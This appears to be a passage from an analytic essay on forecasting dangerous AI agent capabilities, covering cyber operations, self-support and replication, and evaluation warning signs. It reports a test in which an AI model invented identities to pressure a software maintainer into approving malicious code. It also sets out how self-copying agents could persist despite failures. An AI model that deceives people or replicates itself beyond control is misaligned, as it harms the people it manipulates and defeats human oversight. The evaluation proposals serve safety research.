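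People can do the steps that agents still can't, such as passing an identity check or supplying a missing fact. OpenAI's records give a rough idea of how much this help raises completion rates. In October its agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided, and perhaps 70% counting those where a researcher stepped in. On METR's slope, that difference equals almost nine months of progress. An operation with human help can do as much damage as a strictly autonomous one.

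An AI agent's helpers don't have to know what they are helping with. Bot Mutiny, citing Anthropic's account, reports that during an AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code. AISI said its investigations had found no evidence of real-world harm.

Self-support seems to be the capability that most needs reliability. An agent with a 1% chance each day of a fatal mistake has less than a 3% chance of lasting a year. But if it could copy itself, the group might survive even if most copies didn't. Each copy would last 100 days on average, so the group would grow if the typical copy made more than one replacement in that time. The main difficulty would then be making copies, not avoiding every mistake.

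### Evidence that would decide, and warning signs

For AI research, the pace of progress over the next year will be the deciding evidence on whether AI's lack of judgment is holding the work back. If Anthropic keeps improving its models at twice the old rate or faster while experts still reject the research plans its AI proposes, missing judgment isn't preventing acceleration. If progress slows while researchers spend more of their time deciding what to run, judgment probably is the bottleneck. If it slows because experiments are waiting for processors, the bottleneck is computing power, the later limit Davidson describes.

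For cyber operations, an evaluator could test the same models on simulated networks with and without hidden information, allowing one attempt or many, and either no human help or an hour of it. If retries and an hour of help closed most of the performance gap between the two kinds of network, hidden information would be a poor reason to expect a long delay before models become capable of these operations. The simulation should penalise models for being detected, because otherwise retries would look more useful than they are.

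Evaluators could then watch for several warning signs:

- Growth on the hard features: how quickly success rises on a fixed set of tasks with hidden state or vague feedback, since this affects the length of the delay far more than today's gap does.
- Success over many attempts, including on the easiest targets. On METR's slope, an agent reaches a 10% success rate on a given task about 13 months before it reaches 50%, so a test that counts only reliable success on the first try could raise the alarm a year late.
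- The amount of expert help needed to finish a project. If it falls from a week to an hour, far more people could run such projects.
- Progress through the stages of a task. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, AISI's results on its hardest range went from no successes to success in every completed run, so the final score gave no warning.
- How long an agent can keep itself running in a simulated economy, and how often its copies replace themselves.

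Evaluators would also need to test models before their release. METR studied records of Anthropic's unreleased models but didn't test the models itself. Public and private information can differ in important ways. Brinsa reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI hadn't yet doubled the speed of its research, while METR calculated a figure of 1.97 for one leading indicator in the private version of the same report.

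It would help if forecasters said in advance what each result would mean. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of this kind, in which METR and the Forecasting Research Institute questioned eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records). One question was how likely AI progress would be to more than triple in speed if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. A similar survey could cover a smaller step, such as models designing evaluations that METR's staff would use.
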